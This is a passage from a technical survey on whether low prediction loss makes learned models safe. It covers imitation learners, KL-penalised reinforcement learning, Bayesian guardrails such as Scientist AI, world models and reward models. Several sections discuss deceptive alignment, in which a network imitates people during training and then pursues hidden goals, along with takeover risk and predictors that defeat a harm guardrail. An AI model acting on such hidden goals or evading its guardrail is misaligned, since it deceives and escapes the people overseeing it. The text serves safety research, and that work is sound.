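Some researchers would avoid the problem by training a system only to act as people do. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they gained it. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a human.

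A low log loss alone doesn't rule out attempts to seize control, just as it doesn't rule out junk tokens. An excess loss of 0.1 nats over a whole run still allows a 9.5% chance of something people never do. So the case for imitation depends on whether anything would lead an imitator to err by seizing control instead of by making typos.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that a model trained to imitate people might be dangerous. The one that matters most for held-out loss is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network could contain a goal-directed part that imitates people well throughout training, so that training does not change it, and then pursues its own goals afterwards. The network's held-out loss would be as low as an honest imitator's.

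Cohen and Hutter answer that the goal-directed part of the network would never have seen its outputs affect anything beyond the current computation, so it would have no reason to plan for the time after training. They also argue that the network would still have to work out what a person would do, and the goal-directed part would only approve the result. A constant could do that equally well, so further training should gradually remove the part. They admit that this second reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make if different parts share parameters.

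Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to believe that its data came from intelligent beings who simulate our world and will eventually insert a well-timed mistake. Cohen and Hutter object that these beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds they might simulate. They argue that a hypothesis that draws a world directly from the same collection is simpler because it leaves out the beings. David Krueger raised the worry that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler explanation of some human behaviour than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit the whole dataset, in which people are plainly not optimal.

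These replies make a takeover by a pure imitator look unlikely, but they are plausibility arguments and give no bound for a trained network. They also do not apply to systems that plan over the long term to maximize reward, which Cohen and Hutter consider a serious danger.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do prove a bound, for an imitator that hands control back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. It gives each possible model of the demonstrator a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Going down the list from the most probable model, it keeps every model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the list up to and including that model. It then gives each action $a$, after history $h$, the lowest probability that any of these plausible models gives it:

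$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{plausible}} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

If one model assigns probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to act.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. In particular, it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. If the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays on the list forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The price is the demonstrator's time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then

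$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so requests become rarer and rarer, though they may never stop.

In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes/no features, such as a Michelin star, and for each client the agent picks yes for each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes about half a million possible agents. A client quits once the recommendations are more than a hundred times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Roughly 12,000 of those steps called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

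The theorem is far more pessimistic than the simulation. If all the models start with equal weight, its limit on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The same constant appears in the main result, that events unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. For the travel agency, this bound drops below 1 only for events with a probability below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$ under the demonstrator. The theory therefore protects against behaviour the demonstrator would never show, but puts no useful limit on behaviour that is just very rare.

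In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen presented the work, Christiano showed that some of these queries are unavoidable. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely models of a person, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions to make. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model's prediction differs from the rest. Because the models disagree on every decision, the imitator can't distinguish the dangerous one from the harmless ones and has to query the person about all $N$.

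The number of requests therefore grows with $1/w$, whereas the total error of the Bayesian mixture described earlier grows only with $\ln(1/w)$. For a prior weight $w$ of one in a million, that is a million requests, compared with a total error of 13.8 nats. Christiano thought the weight of a correct model of a person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

Cohen accepted the example but found it unrealistic, arguing that most wrong models fail on the first ordinary observations, so the true model's weight should grow exponentially, at least early on. Christiano answered that a competent deceptive model would hardly ever mispredict ordinary observations.

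Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer requests when decisions are yes/no and the person never randomizes. The system adds up the prior weight of the surviving models on each side and asks the person only if the two totals differ by at most $\varepsilon$, an upper limit on the total weight of malign models. If the true model has a weight of at least $\delta$, the system makes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$ requests. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about a thousand requests instead of a million. But Christiano saw a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, in which case the rule doesn't help.

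All of these results assume that the true demonstrator is exactly one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers rarely deploy a pure imitator. In RLHF, they train it further to earn reward while penalizing KL divergence from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty may not keep the new policy close to the people it was supposed to resemble.

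Let $\tau$ be the trusted demonstrator, $\beta$ the imitator and $\pi$ the new policy. Training on log loss makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ small and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ small, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$ can still be infinite because of the same asymmetry as with junk tokens. If the imitator occasionally takes an action the demonstrator never takes, even a policy that copies the imitator exactly has infinite $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$.

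An agent that seeks reward can behave much worse than the imitator. If the imitator shows some pattern of behaviour with probability $q$, an agent that always follows that pattern diverges from the imitator by $\ln(1/q)$. A limit of 20 nats for a whole run therefore lets the agent always do something the imitator would do only once in 485 million runs.

The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that gives shorter programs more weight. For every model of the demonstrator, there is a second model that agrees with it until some simple event first happens and then pursues nearly maximal reward. If the second model's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. No data can change this ratio before the event, because until then the two models make identical predictions. When the event occurs, the agent can adopt the reward-seeking policy while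 diverging from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

For $\Delta = 30$, these extra models raise the imitator's expected loss at that moment by about a billionth of a nat, but an agent with a budget of 21 nats can follow them completely. A real program that searches for good plans would be longer than 30 bits, so an agent would need a larger budget to follow it.

More demonstrations hardly help, because the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is consistent with the earlier limit on the mixture's total error, because that limit applies to an average over histories the demonstrator produces. Here the agent acts instead, so there are no demonstrator actions to show that the extra models are wrong.

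They looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was higher when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the imitator over a 256-token episode, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a middling score of 0.5. Nearly all of the divergence came at the start, because continued silence is easy to predict. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time.

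Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Ten nats correspond to a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real teachers than from the model of them. With the same total budget, silence was at least as common in longer episodes, which is a good reason to limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

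The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple policy, but its simplicity did not come from earning the most reward, and Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian. Perhaps an imitator that generalizes well enough to predict what earns reward in a new situation would also predict how people behave there, and would give the reward-seeking policy very little weight. The theorem sets a minimum for that weight only in the idealized case.

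Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator, an agent allowed to differ from it by 0.01 in total variation can put 1% probability on something the demonstrator would never do. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the reference policy assigns zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues would instead use the imitator that asks for help as the reference. As long as the true model is on its list, its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the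 ensemble might miss a plausible model. Using the imitator as the reference would also limit how far a system can surpass people.

### Using the most pessimistic plausible forecast

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a system that rejects any action whose estimated chance of breaking a safety rule is too high. Its forecaster weighs many theories of the world. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the true risk is no higher than the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts.

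Suppose three theories have weights of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 and imply that an action's risk is 0.001, 0.002 and 0.2, respectively. The weighted average is 0.002, so a system that blocks actions with a risk above 0.01 would allow it. If the third theory is true, the real risk is a hundred times the average. A system that uses the most pessimistic forecast would block the action, but it would also block many harmless ones if the list includes far-fetched theories. The guarantee also requires enough computing power to approximate the Bayesian weights.

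### How Scientist AI keeps confident errors rare

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed argument of this kind. It describes Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Most text in its training data is recorded as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor can be asked whether a claim is true and not just what a person would say. The training target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of $n$ observations. No part of training may reward the predictor for what happens after it answers. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the risk of harm and withholds any answer that would raise that risk too much.

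Part of the argument is that confident errors become rare. A confident error at level $\rho$ occurs when the predictor's probability is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 but the posterior is not within $\rho$ of the same end. With $\rho = 0.02$, a forecast of harm below 1% is a confident error if the posterior is above 2%. In every confident error, the predictor's probability and the posterior differ by more than $\rho/2$. So if the predictor converges to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries in use, the share of confident errors also vanishes.

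The proof is short because it assumes convergence. How rare the errors are after finite training depends on the remaining loss. In the example, each such error adds at least 0.0039 nats of KL divergence from the posterior, so with a mean divergence of 0.0001 nats, they could occur on up to 2.6% of queries. Bengio and colleagues say that some overconfident answers may remain at any finite stage. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept could find these errors, and the paper does not cover adversarial queries.

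### Dangerous predictors among accurate ones

Two predictors can have the same loss even if one makes errors scattered over unimportant questions and the other makes them exactly where the guardrail has to work. The main safety argument therefore doesn't rely on low loss alone. Bengio and colleagues ask how common the second kind of predictor is, and whether training makes it more common.

In this argument, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior $P_n$ determines these odds. Each loss band contains all possible predictors whose training loss falls within a narrow range. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. The enrichment factor $C$ is an upper bound on the factor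 by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

Write $D$ for the set of dangerous predictors, $B$ for a band, and $\nu_t$ for the distribution of predictors after $t$ steps of training. The theorem says that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most $C \cdot R$ at every step:

$$\nu_t(D) = \sum_B \nu_t(D \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le \sum_B C\,\nu_0(D \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C R \sum_B \nu_t(B) = CR$$

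The bound holds however much training moves predictors between bands, because $R$ covers the worst band. If at most one predictor in $10^{12}$ is dangerous in every band and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

The proof is sound, but the two numbers are hard to establish. To suggest that $R$ is tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgements for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

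This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the number could be completely different. If one predictor in a million has a general blind spot for slow manipulation and misjudges all 10,000 turns for that reason, $R$ is at least one in a million. Real models make the same errors across similar questions, so a common cause seems much more likely than 10,000 independent errors.

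In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a geometric one. Suppose a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of a million dimensions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls in those 10,000 dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 2% falls there, the share of dangerous predictors is below $e^{-1{,}950}$, or about $10^{-850}$. But the errors of a trained network don't point in random directions, and Bengio and colleagues note that the estimate can fail badly if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

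Bengio and colleagues expect $C$ to be small because the consequences of the predictor's answers never enter training, so no direct signal favours dangerous predictors. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that does affect training. This argument removes one important cause of enrichment but does not quantify what remains. The network could also still contain a hidden goal-directed process. They argue that such a process would have to show up in the predictor's stated explanations or make many coordinated errors, though they concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words.

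The argument also requires the guardrail to be good enough when it uses the exact posterior. It may not be, because small risks can add up over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%, even though no single answer looks dangerous. The posterior may also miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

The most serious restriction is that the theorem covers only harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the sparsity argument gives no protection when one ordinary wrong forecast is enough to cause a disaster. The theorem also excludes misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. A weaker guarantee holds without the assumption about $C$: the system becomes safe in the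 limit as the predictor approaches the posterior, provided the guardrail is adequate in that limit.

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their claim. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in a narrow band of loss would show that $R$ is not small, or that training has raised their share. Researchers could also check whether anything available to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which members of a band are dangerous. Finding no dangerous predictors would not prove safety. Almost no random network has a loss as low as a trained one, so the share of dangerous predictors is hardest to estimate in the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. Nobody yet has a value of $R$ or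 $C$ for a real system.

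## Experiments in which an optimiser acts on a learned model

The theorems prove that a planner can fail badly with a model whose average loss is low, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. Simulators suit these experiments because a researcher can carry out every plan and compare its true outcome with the model's forecast.

### How a planner uses a dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the state is the position and speed of both parts, and the action is a push. Given a planned series of pushes, the model predicts the state after the first push, then predicts each later state from its previous prediction and the next push. A reward function then scores the predicted path.

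Many planners search with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure and not a loss. In one common setup, the planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After several rounds, it carries out the start of the best plan, observes the real state and plans again. These observations stop prediction errors from building up indefinitely, but every search still favours plans whose results the model overestimates.

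Positions and speeds are continuous, so the model outputs a probability density, and negative log-likelihood replaces cross-entropy as the loss. This loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

### Likelihood against reward

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, coined the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that arises when developers train a model for likelihood and then use it to maximize reward. For 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, they compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned by using it. They measured likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs, runs from the planner's own learning, and points spread over the full range of states and actions.

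On expert data, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on the evenly spread points. A test on evenly spread points scores a model largely on situations that no sensible plan would reach. When the cart-and-pole models learned from evenly spread data, reward peaked and then declined, even though the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data.

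Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model that had a high likelihood but led to bad plans. They started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and had a log-likelihood of 4.83. They then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The two models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in their predictions produced a very different push. The experiment produced in practice the kind of bad model that the theorems on learned rewards construct mathematically. But the researchers searched for this model deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

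As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example in proportion to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the nearest point on an expert run. This improved reward when there were few training examples, but made results more variable when there were many. If all the examples lay very close to the expert's path, the planner did worse, because it strayed from the path and the model had not learned what happens away from it. The method also requires an expert run, which developers usually don't have. Weighting examples by their reward would avoid this, but Lambert and colleagues expected it to make the model accurate near the goal and inaccurate on the way there.

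### Fitting only what affects returns

Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in 2017, called value-aware training. Let $V(s')$ be the total future reward expected from the next state $s'$. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next state and $q$ the model's, the value-aware loss is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}[V(s')]\right)^2$$

Christopher Grimm and colleagues later called a model value-equivalent if, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, it gives the same expected rewards and next-state values as the real environment, even when it is wrong about everything else.

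The difference in the brackets is at most the range of $V$ times the total variation distance, so by Pinsker's inequality a small excess log loss guarantees a small value-aware loss. However, a small value-aware loss does not guarantee a small excess log loss. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, including a bit that flips at every step, have no effect on the task. An otherwise correct model that gave each setting of this bit a probability of one half would have an excess log loss of 0.69 nats per step, but an agent could still use it to plan perfectly.

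The best-known success of this approach is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model of rewards, values and good moves instead of a full model of the board or screen. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found MuZero's model was accurate on the kinds of trajectories it had trained on but generalized poorly to unseen policies. Planning involves searching for new policies, so this limits how much it can improve on what the system already does.

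How much a model's errors harm decisions also depends on the task. In the grid world, Wang and colleagues built a model that was unreliable about a colour bit, and a planner using it succeeded 97% of the time. When they changed the task so that the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard, the planner's success rate with the same model fell to 82%. It stayed at 97% with another model whose total error was slightly higher but concentrated on the flipping bit.

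In their most striking comparison, two models' total squared errors differed by 1%, yet the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were only in irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time with the other. Across 48 such models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for error on the relevant numbers. But the planner was designed to read only the relevant numbers, so errors in the irrelevant ones could not have hurt its performance.

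The seven networks that learned from data are better evidence, and they suggest that the problem is harder to fix. With ordinary training on 20,000 transitions, the planner succeeded 75% of the time. Putting extra weight on the relevant numbers cut this to 35%. The network trained without the irrelevant numbers had the lowest error on the relevant ones, but the planner succeeded only 4% of the time with it because its predicted paths drifted away from anything in its training data. Putting extra weight on the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door gave 79%, but the difference from ordinary training is within the noise. Neither error measure reliably ranked the seven networks by the planner's success rate.

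Another network was trained on random actions, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying the key, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore found no route to the goal and never succeeded, although the network's average error was about as low as that of models with a 97% success rate.

### World models in closed loop

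Recent systems often plan from camera images, using world models that predict either future images or a compressed encoding of them. A closed-loop test measures how often an agent that plans with such a model completes its task. *World-in-World* (2025) ran these tests in four simulated environments and found that success depended more on whether the predicted video responded correctly to the agent's actions than on how realistic it looked. Further training on actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that how well a model ranks plans is more informative than its pixel-by-pixel accuracy.

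*stable-worldmodel* (2026) compared prediction error in successful and failed runs, using 256 runs in each of four settings. Unfamiliar settings raised the error, but even there the errors of successful and failed runs largely overlapped, so a low error was a poor sign that a particular run would succeed. Mild visual changes sharply reduced success rates for most models.

One reason is that a planner only compares plans. Suppose two plans have true costs of 1.0 and 1.2. A model that predicts 5.0 and 5.2 is off by 4 on each but picks the right plan. A model that predicts 1.15 and 1.05 is off by only 0.15 on each but picks the wrong one. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, turn this into a bound. If $c_k$ is the true cost of plan $k$ and $\hat c_k$ the predicted cost, then

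$$\text{regret} \le 2 \inf_{a>0,\,b}\; \max_k \left|a\hat c_k + b - c_k\right|$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ remove any error that only shifts or rescales all the costs together. In the example, the bound is 0 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, which equals the extra cost from the second model's mistake.

To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues froze sets of 128 candidate plans, carried out every plan in a simulator, and checked which one each model would have chosen. They gave six published combinations of world model and task further training by three methods. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choices improved by very different amounts. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the original model's choice and a choice based on true outcomes the training closed:

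| World model and task | Change in prediction error | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, pushing a block | −25% | 57% |
| DINO-WM, getting past a wall | −30% | 17% |
| LeWM, moving between two rooms | −8% | 19% |
| LeWM, reaching with a jointed arm | −13% | 6% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | −23% | 8% |

The wall and cube results are within the noise. Over all 18 cases, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reduction in prediction error and 0.82 with the reduction in the part of that error that can change the order of plans. Prediction error is therefore a useful but weaker signal. The 18 cases come from only six starting models, so neither correlation is precise.

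The improvements shrank further in closed loop. Training raised the success rate in 9 of 13 cases, usually by a few percentage points at most. For the DINO-WM model that closed 57% of the gap, the success rate went from 91% to 90%, a change within the noise, although the block ended up closer to its target. Success rates on most tasks were already so high that better choices could not raise them much.

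Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split prediction error into a part shared by all plans from a given start and errors in the predicted differences between plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of these, replacing the predicted differences with the true ones ranked the plans better than correcting the shared part did, even though it left more total error. Shared error can still reorder the plans if it is large compared with their distance from the goal, because under the usual planning cost it acts like a displaced goal. In a separate test of LeWM, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

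Their study also found that, on the cube task, even a perfect forecast of the encoded outcome was almost useless for ranking plans, because distances in the encoding had hardly any relation to how far the cube was from its target.

A model that learns its own encoding can also achieve low prediction error by making the encoding trivial to predict. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWM's training that prevents this, prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000 and success fell on every task. Like perplexities over different vocabularies, errors measured in different encodings are not comparable.

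They then tried to fix the problem through training, in 72 runs with six training objectives. On the arm task, one objective reduced the error in the differences between plans by 8%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). None of the new objectives produced a confirmed closed-loop gain over ordinary training.

Combining models at planning time has done slightly better. Lu and colleagues found that examining more plans kept improving the choice when plans were ranked by their true outcomes, but the improvement levelled off when they were ranked by predicted outcomes, as the optimiser's curse would suggest. On the block task, they averaged the standardised costs from three LeWM models and added a penalty for disagreement, which raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%. Giving one model three times as many candidate plans, which takes the same amount of computation, resulted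 in 89.3% success. Over nine planned comparisons, however, the average gain was only half a percentage point. The three models differed only in their random seeds and shared most of their errors on the best plans, and averaging can't remove shared errors.

Differences this small may reflect how the models were tested. In *VIScore* (2026), a new model beat its strongest rivals on three tasks when evaluated with the usual single random seed, but it did only about as well as LeWM with three fresh seeds.

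### Simulated people as training partners

A policy can also learn from experience generated by a learned model. Training a robot with real people is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers often use simulated people and judge them by how closely they resemble human data. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most lifelike simulated people are the best training partners.

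One study built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. Some followed rules fitted to human recordings, some were neural networks, and two of the driver models accelerated at random. The study trained a robot policy against each model, with three random seeds, and then tested it against versions of all the models fitted to separate recordings. The policy's average reward over these tests measured how good its model was for training.

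The researchers then scored each model's resemblance to people in several ways. One was the KL divergence between the human and simulated distributions of physical features such as speed and acceleration. Others compared compressed descriptions of whole movements. The table shows what would happen if a developer picked the best-scoring model on each measure, where 0 means that it was the best training partner and 1 the worst. Ranges cover two methods of compression, each with several settings:

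| Measure used to pick the model | Motorway | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over features | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence of speed alone | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance (overall difference in distribution) | 0.00–0.85 | 1.00 |
| Coverage (share of human behaviour reproduced) | 0.00–0.61 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Density (closeness to typical human behaviour) | 0.01–0.85 | 0.00–0.07 |

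On the motorway, the averaged KL divergence ranked a simple neural network as the best partner. This network matched each physical feature closely but crashed in 63% of its simulated runs. In the handover, the worst-ranked model was one whose movements looked among the most human.

How closely the training partner resembled the test partner did not predict a policy's score either. Against one rule-based driver, the policy trained with that same kind of driver earned 26.9, less than policies trained with five other kinds. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners teach a policy to cope, as long as the partners are not completely random. Policies trained with the two random drivers did poorly.

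The study is weaker evidence against held-out loss than it appears from the table. Its KL divergence compares the overall distribution of one feature at a time, so a simulated driver can match the distribution of human speeds while choosing the wrong speed at every moment. Held-out cross-entropy would penalise those choices. The tests also involved no real people. Five of the eight kinds of simulated driver crashed in over 44% of runs, which gives an advantage to policies trained in erratic traffic.

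### Reward models

To predict which of two answers a person will prefer, a reward model gives each one a score $r$. In the standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance that the first answer wins is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. The cross-entropy for one pair is then

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13 nats, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13 nats. Benchmarks usually report accuracy instead, which is how often the preferred answer gets the highest score, regardless of the margin. A model that ranks every pair correctly by a margin of 0.01 has an accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.69 nats, about the same as giving each answer a 50% chance.

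Accuracy predicts results well when the reward model only has to choose among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 113 reward models picked the correct answer out of four. It then used each one for Best-of-N, choosing among 16 answers per question from a single language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between accuracy and the average result was 0.87. This fits the theory, because Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and a search through 16 answers is short. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among only the best ones.

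The relationship is weaker when a language model trains on the rewards. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little.

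The way training works explains part of this. In the simplest case, each possible answer $y$ has its own adjustable logit, which sets its probability $\pi(y)$. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, hardly anything changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer.

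The experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judges. Five of the six reward models tested were trained on different mixtures of answers. The sixth was a copy of the true reward with the differences between answers reduced but the ranking unchanged. All six gave rewards on the same overall scale. The perfectly accurate copy improved the policy much more slowly than models with accuracies of about 60% to 66% on the policy's own answers.

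After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues warn that the negative sign depends on which reward models are included, and one of the six was an artificial model built to be accurate but slow to optimise. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

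A reward model's accuracy on other models' answers could be misleading. The reward model that had seen none of the policy's own answers was right on 76% of pairs from a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy, and training the policy on it worked poorly. Training on a learned reward sometimes improved the policy faster at first than training on the true reward. With longer training, however, the policy's true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and could fall, as in the over-optimisation curves that Leo Gao and colleagues had published earlier. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training continues.

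A mistaken reward can even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that gives the best answer too rarely. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and every other answer has a reward of −1. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 260 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scored that answer at −1, the policy would converge directly on the best one. Mistakes about answers that already score below the policy's average usually make little difference.

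Shang and colleagues then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

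They also prove that wrong rewards for sufficiently rare answers have almost no effect on training over a limited time. This is compatible with the theorems on learned rewards, in which a single overrated rare answer can ruin the policy, because those theorems concern the policy that is best under the learned reward, however long it takes to find. Ordinary training starts from the policy's own answers and may stop long before it finds the overrated one. In the proof, however, the probability below which an answer counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with training time, so the protection weakens quickly.

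## Experiments with policies copied from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy a demonstrator. To teach a robot arm, a person steers it through the task many times while cameras and joint sensors record. Each recorded moment becomes a training example, in which the policy receives the images and joint positions and predicts the person's next action. After training, the robot carries out the actions the policy predicts. The policy doesn't search for plans, so it has no tendency to pick overrated ones, but its actions still determine its next inputs.

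Validation loss doesn't measure how a policy's own mistakes change the situations it faces later. Developers score a policy on the situations that the demonstrator reached in held-out recordings, just as they score a language model on real preceding text. A policy that would have knocked over a cup in the third second still gets a picture of an upright cup in the fourth. Even so, the bounds given earlier show that a small enough total log loss over a whole run guarantees good imitation. But robot policies are often trained to minimise other losses, and only experiments can show how well their validation scores predict success.

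### Held-out error and success on a real arm

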